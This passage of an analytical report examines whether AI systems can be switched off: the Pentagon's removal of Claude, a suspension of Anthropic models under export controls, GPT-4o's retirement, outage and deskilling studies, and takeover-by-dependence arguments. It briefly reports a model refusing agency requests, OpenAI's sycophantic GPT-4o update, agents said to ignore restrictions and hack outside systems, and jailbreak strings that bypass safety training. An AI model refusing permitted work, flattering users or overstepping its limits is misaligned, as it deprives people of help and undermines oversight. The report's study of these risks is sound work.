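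A phase-out can make sense even when the risk is real, though Anthropic pointed out in court that keeping a supposedly dangerous supplier for six more months looked inconsistent. Suppose each month of continued use carried an expected harm of $50 million, stopping at once in wartime would do $1 billion of harm, and an orderly replacement would cost $200 million. A six-month phase-out would then cost $500 million in all, half as much as an immediate stop, while keeping the model for another five years would cost $3 billion. If the expected harm were more than about $133 million a month, stopping immediately would be better, so a department that truly expected sabotage during a war would have found six months hard to justify.

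Michael said that by 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). If he was right, the department took about seven months to make a move that Saunders had expected to take at least a year. OpenAI had agreed within hours of the blacklisting to supply the classified networks, and the department also brought in xAI, Elon Musk's company. After public criticism, OpenAI then added limits on surveillance much like one of the restrictions the department had rejected.

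### Did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael also said in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". The BBC reported on 5 October that, according to its sources, people were still using Claude in Maven in late September. In early October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Claude. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a television interview that the military had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that he listed models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, as well as openly available models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

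None of the officials was neutral. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic. Sankar had a reason to make switching models sound easy, because he said customers' ability to do so was driving Palantir's commercial growth. But Michael and the BBC's sources may both have been partly right. Palantir may have moved Maven's main functions to other models by the summer while some users kept choosing Claude for their own tasks. Sankar said people who build applications on the platform pick the model themselves. An official may therefore consider a system converted once the new model is running, even though some people still use the old one, and that remaining use would be the main concern if the old model were dangerous.

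The Defense Department may also have been adopting one Anthropic model while removing another. According to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began deploying Mythos in April. Mythos was a new Anthropic model that was good at finding security flaws.

Users disagree about whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael said military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. An IT contractor quoted in Air Force Times thought Claude was the best model and complained that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build automated agents, so the comparison is weak evidence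 about the models themselves.

The courts have not settled the dispute. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and blocked the government-wide ban. She noted that the department could still choose its own suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and it was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then the military had rebuilt much of its work around other models. Even if Anthropic wins, the department would have to rebuild that work again to bring Claude back.

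### Who could have switched off the military's Claude?

In the memo that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. The company delivers a finished model that runs on computers outside the company's control. Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to be trained separately, and the department and its cloud providers test it before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had secret access, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

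The department and its contractors could technically stop Claude on these networks, but Anthropic, the company that made it, could not. Anthropic could have refused to supply later models. If it had discovered a dangerous fault in the current one, it could only have warned the department and asked it to stop using the model.

Michael's second worry was that a model may refuse an instruction because of how its maker trained it, even if nobody can alter it from outside. This happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. The appeals court took the possibility seriously, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals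 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Testing a model on realistic tasks can reduce this risk but can't rule it out, and the risk applies to other companies' models too.

Part of the case against Anthropic was therefore that it might be able to interrupt a service the military needed. Customers who depend on a system have good reason to want one that no outsider can stop. The US government acted on a similar wish by buying GPS satellites that could not degrade the civilian signal. If other large customers insist on running models on their own computers for the same reason, AI companies will have less power to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

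### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Most of Anthropic's customers use its models over the internet, and Anthropic can end their access itself. It launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its most advanced models, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it disabled both for everyone, after the US government issued an export-control directive over access by foreign nationals. It began restoring them on 1 July.

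The directive concerned foreigners, but Americans also lost access to the models. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so blocking users in other countries may not be enough to comply. An online company usually knows a customer's e-mail address and payment card but not their citizenship. Unless it can check every user, it may have to cut off everyone to be sure of excluding foreigners. This probably explains why the shutdown was so broad. In its notice, Anthropic referred to a directive to "suspend all access".

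A model used around the world could thus be stopped within a day, in practice as well as technically. The Commerce Department, which enforces these export rules, had to deal with only one company. It did not need to find the customers, persuade them or wait for them to rebuild anything. Users in other countries did not have to agree with the decision or know about it beforehand.

The order probably did customers little harm, mainly because the models were so new. A software company that had moved its product to Fable 5 on launch day would have had to switch back, and might have lost several days of engineering work. But its older model had been good enough the week before, and its staff still knew how to use it. The withdrawal covered only the two new models, so Anthropic's earlier ones remained available, as did its competitors' models. Customers went without the best models for 19 days,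 and Anthropic lost sales. Collingridge's argument that a technology is easiest to control early applies here on a scale of days. A year later, many customers might have depended on these models for work that older ones could not do, and the same order would have been far more disruptive.

### GPT-4o comes back

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu without warning. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and most of them used the default model, so the change affected nearly all of them.

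Many users were angry. Some had refined their instructions for GPT-4o over months and found that GPT-5 gave worse results. Others missed GPT-4o's warmth and described losing a friend. Altman promised the next day to restore the model for paying subscribers, and by 12 August it was on their menu again. Free users did not get it back. Altman said that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever retired the model.

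The protesters were probably a small share of those affected, but they included paying customers who could cancel their subscriptions. OpenAI had the technical means and full authority to keep GPT-4o off, but it restored the model because of consequences it had underestimated. Sourbut predicted in 2023 that emotional attachment might make AI as hard to unplug as economic need would. GPT-4o is an early but mild example, because the company wanted to replace a product and had no urgent reason to resist the protests.

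On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people. Free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so the share was higher among users who still could. Some users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

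This time, users had 15 days' notice. Over those six months, most of them had become used to newer models, and OpenAI had added settings that let people make ChatGPT's tone warmer. As with LIBOR, GPT-4o became easier to end as fewer people used it. After removing it from ChatGPT, OpenAI continued at first to offer it to developers, who could build it into their own products, so the model was still running.

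OpenAI had once stopped a version of GPT-4o because of how it behaved. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, even when they expressed harmful ideas. It began to undo the update three days later. The rollback was easy because the previous version was available and users had no time to become attached to the new one. When OpenAI later retired GPT-4o, it gave low use as its reason, although several families had by then sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged delusions or suicide.

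### Comparing the three cases

The table separates the civilian agencies from the Defense Department, and OpenAI's first attempt to remove GPT-4o from its second.

| Case | Time in use before the order | Who ordered it | Notice | Time until use stopped | Did it return? | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, civilian agencies | About six months under the government-wide deal | President Trump | None | Hours to about a week in many agencies | Court blocked the ban in August 2026 | Other models, or none |
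| Claude, Defense Department | About 20 months | President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth | Six months, later extended | About seven months, though accounts of Maven conflict | No, as of October 2026 | Models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Three days | US Commerce Department | Almost none | Same day | Yes, from 1 July 2026 | Older Claude models and competitors' models |
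| GPT-4o, August 2025 | 15 months | OpenAI | None | Almost immediately | Yes, within days, for paying users | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 21 months | OpenAI | 15 days | On the announced date | No, in ChatGPT | Newer GPT-5 models |

The provider cut-offs were much faster than the removal at the Pentagon because one company could stop the model for everyone at once. However, the provider cannot easily tell which customers are coping and which are in trouble, so a hospital loses the model at the same moment as a student writing an essay. When an organisation removes the model itself, it can work through its systems in order of importance and keep the model a little longer where stopping it would be dangerous. It can also use that freedom to delay, as some Pentagon staff did.

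The speed of removal depended on more than how long people had used the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT almost instantly after 15 months, while the Pentagon took seven months to remove Claude after using it for 20. The Pentagon's work was more tightly connected to the model, and the department was fighting a war. But the President had also given it six months, and organisations tend to use the time they have, so it may have been able to move faster if it had to.

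All three cases were mainly substitutions. Some civilian offices may have gone without AI for a while, and some military staff returned to Excel, but no one ordered an organisation to do its work without AI. Even Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 covered a single product. The Pentagon had more AI suppliers after the dispute than before. Michael called its reliance on one model a mistake and said he wanted several, all on the same terms. Having several models makes each one easier to remove, because another is ready to take over. It could also make AI as a whole harder to remove, because staff would never need to practise working without it. The spare models would not help if a problem affected all of them, such as a security flaw in shared software.

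The reasons for the orders also limit what we can learn about safety from these cases. The Pentagon removed Claude after a quarrel over contract terms and trust, the Commerce Department was enforcing export controls, and OpenAI was replacing an old product. None of the three acted because a model had begun to behave dangerously on its own, so nobody had to notice subtle misbehaviour, trace it to the model and decide whether the evidence was strong enough to justify the disruption.

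A dangerous fault would also have left the Pentagon less time. If analysts had found in March 2026 that Claude was sometimes corrupting the information used to select targets in Iran, the department could not have waited until September, or even the month or more that Stanley thought it needed to begin. It would have had to stop using Claude that day, before the replacements were ready, and rely on officers who could still do the work by hand. The Pentagon probably had the technical means to cut Claude off, since the civilian agencies had blocked the same model within days. It is much less certain that its commanders would have given the order during a war.

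## How much do institutions now depend on AI?

Civilian agencies and the Pentagon both used Claude, but the Pentagon depended on it more and took much longer to remove it. Interruptions can measure this kind of dependency because they show what happens to the work when the AI stops, which surveys of how many people use AI cannot show.

AI use is common but often light. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. An employee who only uses a chatbot to edit an email every few months would hardly notice an outage.

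At the other extreme, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Even this figure does not show what would happen if Claude stopped. Programs it had already written would keep running, but new work would probably slow down a great deal, and engineers might struggle to repair code they had reviewed but not written.

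### Trading programs during AI outages

AI services fail often enough for researchers to study the effects. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, collected 8,189 reports of failures from company status pages, archives and news, and merged the duplicates into a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Just over half were at companies that make AI models, and most of the rest were at internet infrastructure companies, which Wu included for comparison. The 17 model companies had 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted between an hour and a day, averaging under four hours. At least one of these companies was having such a disruption about one-seventh of the time.

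Wu compared these outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records every transaction. Some people run programs that trade there automatically, for example by buying a digital token on one exchange and selling it for more on another. They usually have to publish a new program on the blockchain before using it, so the record shows both when new programs appear and what existing ones trade. If people write these programs with AI, an outage should delay new releases. If the programs also use AI while trading, an outage should reduce trading too.

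For each of 650 days, Wu counted the operators who released a new trading program that day, and the hours of disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic on that day and the three days before. Wu used a statistical model to estimate the effect of an eight-hour disruption, allowing for the day of the week and the month. Releases fell to an estimated 67% of their usual level on the day of the disruption, with a plausible range from 49% to 92%. They were at 82% one day later, 66% two days later and 123% three days later.

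If ten operators each normally released one program a day, these estimates would mean about 34 releases over the four days instead of 40. Operators seem to have finished some but not all of the delayed work by the fourth day. This catch-up is uncertain, because the estimate for that day is also consistent with no change.

Programs already running kept trading during the outages. Trades that exploited price differences stayed at 99% of their usual number, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 4%. Another kind of trade, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, was well below normal. These trades depend on sudden price changes, and Wu could not establish whether the outages contributed to the shortfall.

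The same operators published other kinds of programs at nearly the usual rate on outage days, so a general slowdown on the blockchain probably does not explain the fall in new trading programs. Accounting for failures at cloud companies made almost no difference to the result. But the blockchain does not show which operators used AI, which company's model they used or whether they switched to another during an outage. Wu's hourly analysis found that releases fell by about a third during OpenAI's outages, but it found no clear fall when it counted all the model companies' outages together. Operators may have relied mainly on OpenAI, or the effect may be less robust than the daily figures suggest.

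The existing programs predictably kept trading. They have to respond within milliseconds, and a language model on a distant server takes several seconds, so they could not have been using one for each trade. But if a bank sends every customer's question to an AI model, that service stops as soon as the model does. If the bank uses AI only to write its software, customers might notice nothing during a one-day outage, but over a year without AI the bank could fall behind on repairs and on changes that new laws require.

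### Four days without language models

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what people do when they lose AI. Researchers from the South Korean university KAIST asked ten heavy users of language models to work without them for four consecutive days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English teacher. The participants wrote diary entries whenever they felt the urge to use a model, and gave interviews afterwards.

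Much of the work took longer. Participants found it tiring to choose search terms and piece together the results, and they often underestimated how long a task would take. The English teacher was nervous about how long it took to find materials. Some participants put tasks off until the study ended, or gave them up. One graduate student usually had ChatGPT correct her English before she wrote to her professor, and decided during the study that her English did not have to be perfect. An undergraduate said she would not have taken part during a week when she had a coding assignment, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

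Participants said they understood their work better when they had to reason through it themselves, and felt that the results were more their own. They were reluctant to bother other people with questions, but two who did found the answers more helpful than a model's.

All ten said that using language models had held back their skills. The developer described being unable to catch a single bug. Oh and colleagues interpreted these difficulties as signs that people had arranged their work around instant help, rather than as personal failings or lost ability. Both explanations could be right. Some people may have forgotten how to find a bug and need to relearn it, and others may just need a longer deadline because they allowed too little time for the task.

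A study of ten people is far too small to estimate how much work would suffer in an office, let alone a country. The researchers chose people who depended heavily on language models, had no comparison group and relied on self-reports. Participants also knew they would get their models back after four days, so they could leave the hardest tasks until then. The study shows how work can suffer, and it suggests that a short interruption may look less harmful than it is because people postpone work.

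### Italy's month without ChatGPT

In April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned late that month. Researchers used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to estimate the block's effect. They compared the change in Italian programmers' activity with the change in nearby countries over the same period. If activity fell by 10% in Italy and 4% in those countries, for example, they would attribute about six percentage points of the fall to the block.

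The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published their first results while the ban was still in force. Their 2023 paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output, measured only by software releases, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. A release is a finished version of a program that others can install. On an average day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation made a release, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. Other measures of these programmers' output did not change significantly, and programmers who listed no organisation showed no clear effect on any measure.

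The economists later replaced this paper with a larger study that reached a different conclusion. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant change in overall output, although Italian programmers resolved fewer of the reported problems in their projects. Less experienced programmers did slightly more work after losing ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes, possibly because ChatGPT had been giving novices wrong answers that they could not recognise as wrong. The study counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, a crude measure because a veteran programmer could have opened an account late.

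A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), covered the whole ban. It found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among the less experienced.

| Analysis | Programmers | Time studied after the ban began | Overall result | Less experienced programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | About a week | Releases halved for two days in one group | No clear effect on those with newer accounts |
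| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days | No significant change in output | Produced slightly more |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks, including four after the ban | Productivity fell by 6.4% | Lost the most |

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to judge the effect, because programmers design, write, test and revise software over longer cycles. A programmer might finish work already under way in the first week and run into trouble only when starting something new. This could explain why the longer study found a loss, but the conflicting results for novices show that the findings also depend heavily on the measure and the period studied. None of the three studies supports the claim that the ban halved Italian programmers' output.

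The ban was also easy to avoid. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose suddenly after the ban began. Programmers could still use rival chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measured the loss of convenient access to one product, which was much less important to programming in 2023 than AI is now. If an AI system that writes 90% of a company's code stopped, the loss would probably be much larger than 6.4%.

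Other researchers used the ban to study the stock-market values of Italian companies. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) presented their work as evidence that the ban hurt business. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so they don't directly show whether anyone's work stopped.

### Do people lose the skills they would need?

An institution can lose more when its AI stops than it gained when the AI arrived. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed experiments in real workplaces and found that AI typically raised productivity by 15% to 30%. Suppose ten people in an office each handle ten cases a day, and AI raises this to 12.5. Eight people could then handle the same 100 cases. If the office lets two people go and the AI later stops, the remaining eight can handle only 80 cases, or 72 if they have also become 10% slower at working by hand.

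Some of the best evidence on whether people lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). If the patients in the two periods were similar, doctors working without AI found no adenoma in about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would once have found.

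The researchers told The Hospitalist that each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and that the decline appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning anyone to use AI, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, and suggested that the heavier workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research because it comes from a single non-randomised study.

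A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

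| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate stayed above its starting level after they lost access to AI, but mainly because the doctors who had found the most polyps from the start did most of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, so they had gained little from AI that they could lose. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase (one did only 14), and the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain in skill.

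The two studies also tested doctors in different situations. The Polish doctors still had AI for some patients when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people no longer have the tool. If so, patients would be most at risk just after a sudden shutdown, while their doctors were getting used to searching the whole screen again. That the loss fades remains a hypothesis, because the studies also counted different growths in different patients.

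The evidence from customer support is more reassuring. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied support agents whose AI assistant suggested replies. According to Wu, agents who had used the assistant for several months stayed faster even when it went down. They had apparently learned from its suggestions.

The difference between the tools may explain why the agents kept their speed while the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas. A support agent can read a good reply, use it and remember it for the next customer. A detection tool shows a doctor where to look this time, but the doctor may learn little about how to search. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had such a tool. People do not necessarily learn from written suggestions either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that some of the gains in experiments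 may come from workers who paste in the AI's answer unchanged, and those workers would have learned little that they could use during an outage.

The support agents also went without their assistant only briefly, so they had little time to forget what they had learned. Speed is only part of the job. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, found that an assistant helped support agents respond faster but did not improve the study's objective measure of service quality. The study left long-term learning and loss of skill to future research.

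### From hours to months

None of these studies followed a hospital, bank or government office through an unexpected loss of the AI it used every day. The doctors in Norway gave up one tool on a planned date, and most of the other evidence comes from programmers, students and traders. The interruptions also did not resemble a general shutdown of AI. When OpenAI has an outage, its customers can often switch to Anthropic or Google. This does not always work, because AI companies share some infrastructure. Most reports in Wu's registry gave no cause, but 27% of the disruptions with a known cause began at a cloud company that the AI provider relied on. In November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that carries much of the world's internet traffic, disrupted ChatGPT and many other services.

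The length of a shutdown matters as much as the lack of alternatives. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims each working day, and its staff can process 1,100 a day with AI but only 700 without it. A one-day outage leaves 300 claims waiting, which the office clears in three days once the AI returns. After 90 working days without AI, 27,000 claims are waiting, and the office needs 270 working days with AI to catch up. A family that applies on the last day of the shutdown waits about five weeks before anyone looks at its claim.

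People would also adapt during a long shutdown. If, after 30 days, the office had trained enough staff to process 1,000 claims a day, the backlog would stop growing at 9,000. The office might also simplify its forms or drop checks that achieve little. We can't learn from an outage of a few hours how quickly an institution would make such changes, because everyone expects the AI to be back before the changes are finished.

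A director who multiplies the harm from a one-day outage by 90 may underestimate the harm from a 90-day shutdown. In the benefits office, a one-day outage delays a new claim by less than half a day and does families almost no harm. Ninety times that harm would still look small, but a family that waits five weeks for money may be unable to pay its rent.

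## Does the record of older systems carry over to AI?

Tax computers, share registries and power grids became hard to stop because so much other work came to depend on them. Several writers expect AI to go the same way, with worse results, because a dangerous AI system might do harm that nobody could repair. Their argument has four steps:

1. Organisations build useful AI into important work, because those that do so outperform those that don't.
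2. The more work depends on AI, the more it costs to stop.
3. Evidence of danger will be ambiguous, and experts will disagree about it.
4. The people in charge will therefore fail to stop the AI in time.

### The argument from dependence

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives an early version of the argument that people could come to depend on AI too much to shut it down. It describes a scenario in which AI systems run energy grids and hold practical knowledge that nobody else has. People hand over more and more tasks and forget how to do them, until shutting the systems down becomes "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible". The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, similarly expects that people may one day be as unable to turn off AI as they are to turn off social media or the internet.

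The fullest version of this argument is *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one example, two investment firms use equally good AI to choose trades. One has staff check every recommendation, while the other follows the AI without checking. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. In another example, a hospital that saves 100 lives a week adopts AI and saves 200. Removing the AI would no longer look like a return to normal, because another 100 patients a week would die.

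MIRI accepts that people can physically switch off servers, but calls "we can just shut it down" a "fabricated option", because no leader or group of experts has enough public trust to get everyone to act together. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and Americans voluntarily dimmed their lights for one minute instead.

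The Edison story is weak evidence, because the tribute would have prevented no harm and refusing it was sensible. When the danger was obvious, on 11 September 2001, one official had American airspace cleared in under three hours. The argument therefore depends on cases where the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and the record supports it better there. After the first 737 MAX crash, the American aviation regulator had an estimate of about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying.

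Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They call shutdown a practical and effective safeguard in many settings. They say it works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Dependence threatens the last condition, because an organisation may keep its legal authority and its access to the machines but have no workable alternative to them. They add that an organisation can avoid this by keeping its fallbacks and expertise.

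A high cost of stopping is not enough to establish the argument's conclusion. Suppose that stopping a widely used AI system would cost $1 trillion, and that the system might do $100 trillion of harm, half of which a shutdown would avert. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 2%. If everyone accepted these figures and thought the chance was 10%, they would have good reason to stop. The conclusion therefore follows only if people also disagree about the probability, bear only part of the harm, or lack the authority to act. For example, if half of a government's advisers put the chance at 20% and the other half at 0.5%, both groups can apply the 2% threshold correctly and still deadlock.

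*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why leaders might lose interest in shutting AI down. It defines gradual disempowerment as a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government, without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people's work and participation, and that AI removes that need. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If AI pushes wages down by a tenth, the government loses 8% of its revenue and has a strong reason to act. If wage taxes supply only 20% and taxes on AI companies supply the rest, the same fall in wages costs it 2%, while a shutdown would cut off most of its revenue.

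Kulveit and colleagues also considered whether people would notice this and stop it together. They thought people might fail to, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. This is a forecast about whole societies, and no case in the record of older systems is large enough to test it.

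### The case that people will keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the argument from its first step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to spread through high-stakes work, because organisations have to change their procedures, staff and legal arrangements before they can use it. They also expect careless companies to lose out to competitors. In driverless cars, for example, Uber and Cruise dropped out after serious accidents, while the more careful Waymo expanded. They want organisations to monitor AI systems and limit what they may do, so that safety does not depend on a single off switch.

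This is a good reply to MIRI's example of the two investment firms. Suppose the firm that follows its AI blindly earns an extra $10 million a year but has a 5% chance each year of a disaster like Knight Capital's, which cost $460 million. Its expected loss is $23 million a year, so the firm that checks its AI does better. But if the AI improves until the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss falls to $4.6 million and the firm that follows blindly does better. It also does better if somebody else bears the loss. Competition therefore protects the public best when AI is unreliable and its users pay for its mistakes, and much less when failures are rare and enormous and outsiders bear the losses.

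Slow adoption also protects unevenly, because many businesses still use AI lightly while programmers at AI companies already rely on it for most of their code. Limits on what AI may do can fail too. Ben Rhodes's *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI's agents ignored restrictions and hacked outside systems.

Organisations may also keep more human staff than the argument assumes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even AI with general, human-level abilities does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, offices will keep some employees who understand the work and could run a reduced service while the AI is off.

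Institutions have learned to manage other dangerous technologies. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine all developed regulators, standards and professional habits that make it normal to ground a plane or withdraw a drug. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this as a serious objection, but reply that past success doesn't show whether institutions will adapt to AI quickly enough. Much of that learning followed accidents that societies survived. The strength of the optimistic case therefore depends on whether AI causes limited, visible harm before it can cause irreparable harm.

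Rhodes calls it a myth "that we can do nothing". In his account, AI companies say that only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say that they are in a race with China. Each of these parties has some power to stop, even if acting alone would mean large losses. MIRI would answer, fairly, that being able to stop is different from being likely to. But its prediction that people won't stop also needs evidence, and institutions have switched off heavily used systems before.

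### One model or all of them

In several ways, an AI model is easier to stop than a 1960s tax computer. Many customers reach it through the company that made it, which can cut them all off in a day. Companies replace their models every few months, so customers get regular practice at switching, whereas the American tax agency has spent decades on one replacement. Rival companies sell models that can do much of the same work. Even MIRI, which is pessimistic about shutdown, notes that AI makes it cheaper to abandon old software, because it can rebuild programs and convert data to new formats.

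These advantages mostly make it easier to swap one model for another. Suppose a hospital group fears a fault in its AI that would do $1 billion of harm, half of which it could avert by stopping the model now. Moving to a rival's model would cost $5 million, so the group should move if the chance of a fault is above 1%. Doing without AI would cost $400 million, so the group should do that only if the chance is above 80%. If every model on the market has the same fault, switching won't help, and the group has to decide whether to give up AI.

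The record of older systems is a poor guide to removing a single AI model and a better guide to giving up AI in general. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about seven months because it had other models to use. An office that had to work without any AI would be more like an Australian broker without CHESS, the country's only system for settling share trades.

Whether rival models would share a fault depends on its cause. Companies train their models on similar data by similar methods, so the models are likely to share some weaknesses. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made freely available models ignore their safety training, and then tried them on commercial models. At best, the strings worked for about two-thirds of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2, but for only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. These models are now obsolete,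 but the result suggests that a weakness can affect several companies' models and barely affect another's.

A widely used model also supports many kinds of work. The tax agency can list the 37 connections to its master file. An AI company may know its direct customers, but those customers build products for other businesses, which may not know whose model they are using. Whoever orders a shutdown would have to guess how much disruption it would cause, and a cautious official might overestimate it.

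There may also be little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues compared an AI emergency to a gas leak in a rocket, where engineers may have only moments between finding the leak and the explosion. A company can disable its model within hours of deciding to, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so delay is more likely to come from reaching the decision. A board that meets monthly, or a cabinet that wants a scientific review, could use up all the time available.

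Open-weight models have no central switch. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with suitable computers can copy and run it. A developer can stop offering the model but cannot recall the copies. Hendrycks and colleagues see some hope because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and governments could track the specialised chips this takes, much as they track uranium. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so tracking chips would do more to prevent the training of new dangerous models than to find copies of existing ones.

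Users may also resist a shutdown. Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that some AI systems would gain a "fanbase" that fought attempts to shut them down. They also expected some people to argue that AI systems deserve rights, and that switching one off could come to seem like murder. In 2025, users persuaded OpenAI to restore GPT-4o.

Rivalry between companies and countries is a more serious obstacle. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that no country or company can slow down alone. They describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing whatever the other does, although both would do better if both stopped. Suppose each of two countries gains 4 points by continuing, but does 3 points of expected harm to itself and 3 to the other. Continuing leaves a country 1 point better off than stopping, whatever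 the other does. But if both continue, each gains 4 points and loses 6, ending up 2 points worse off than if both had stopped.

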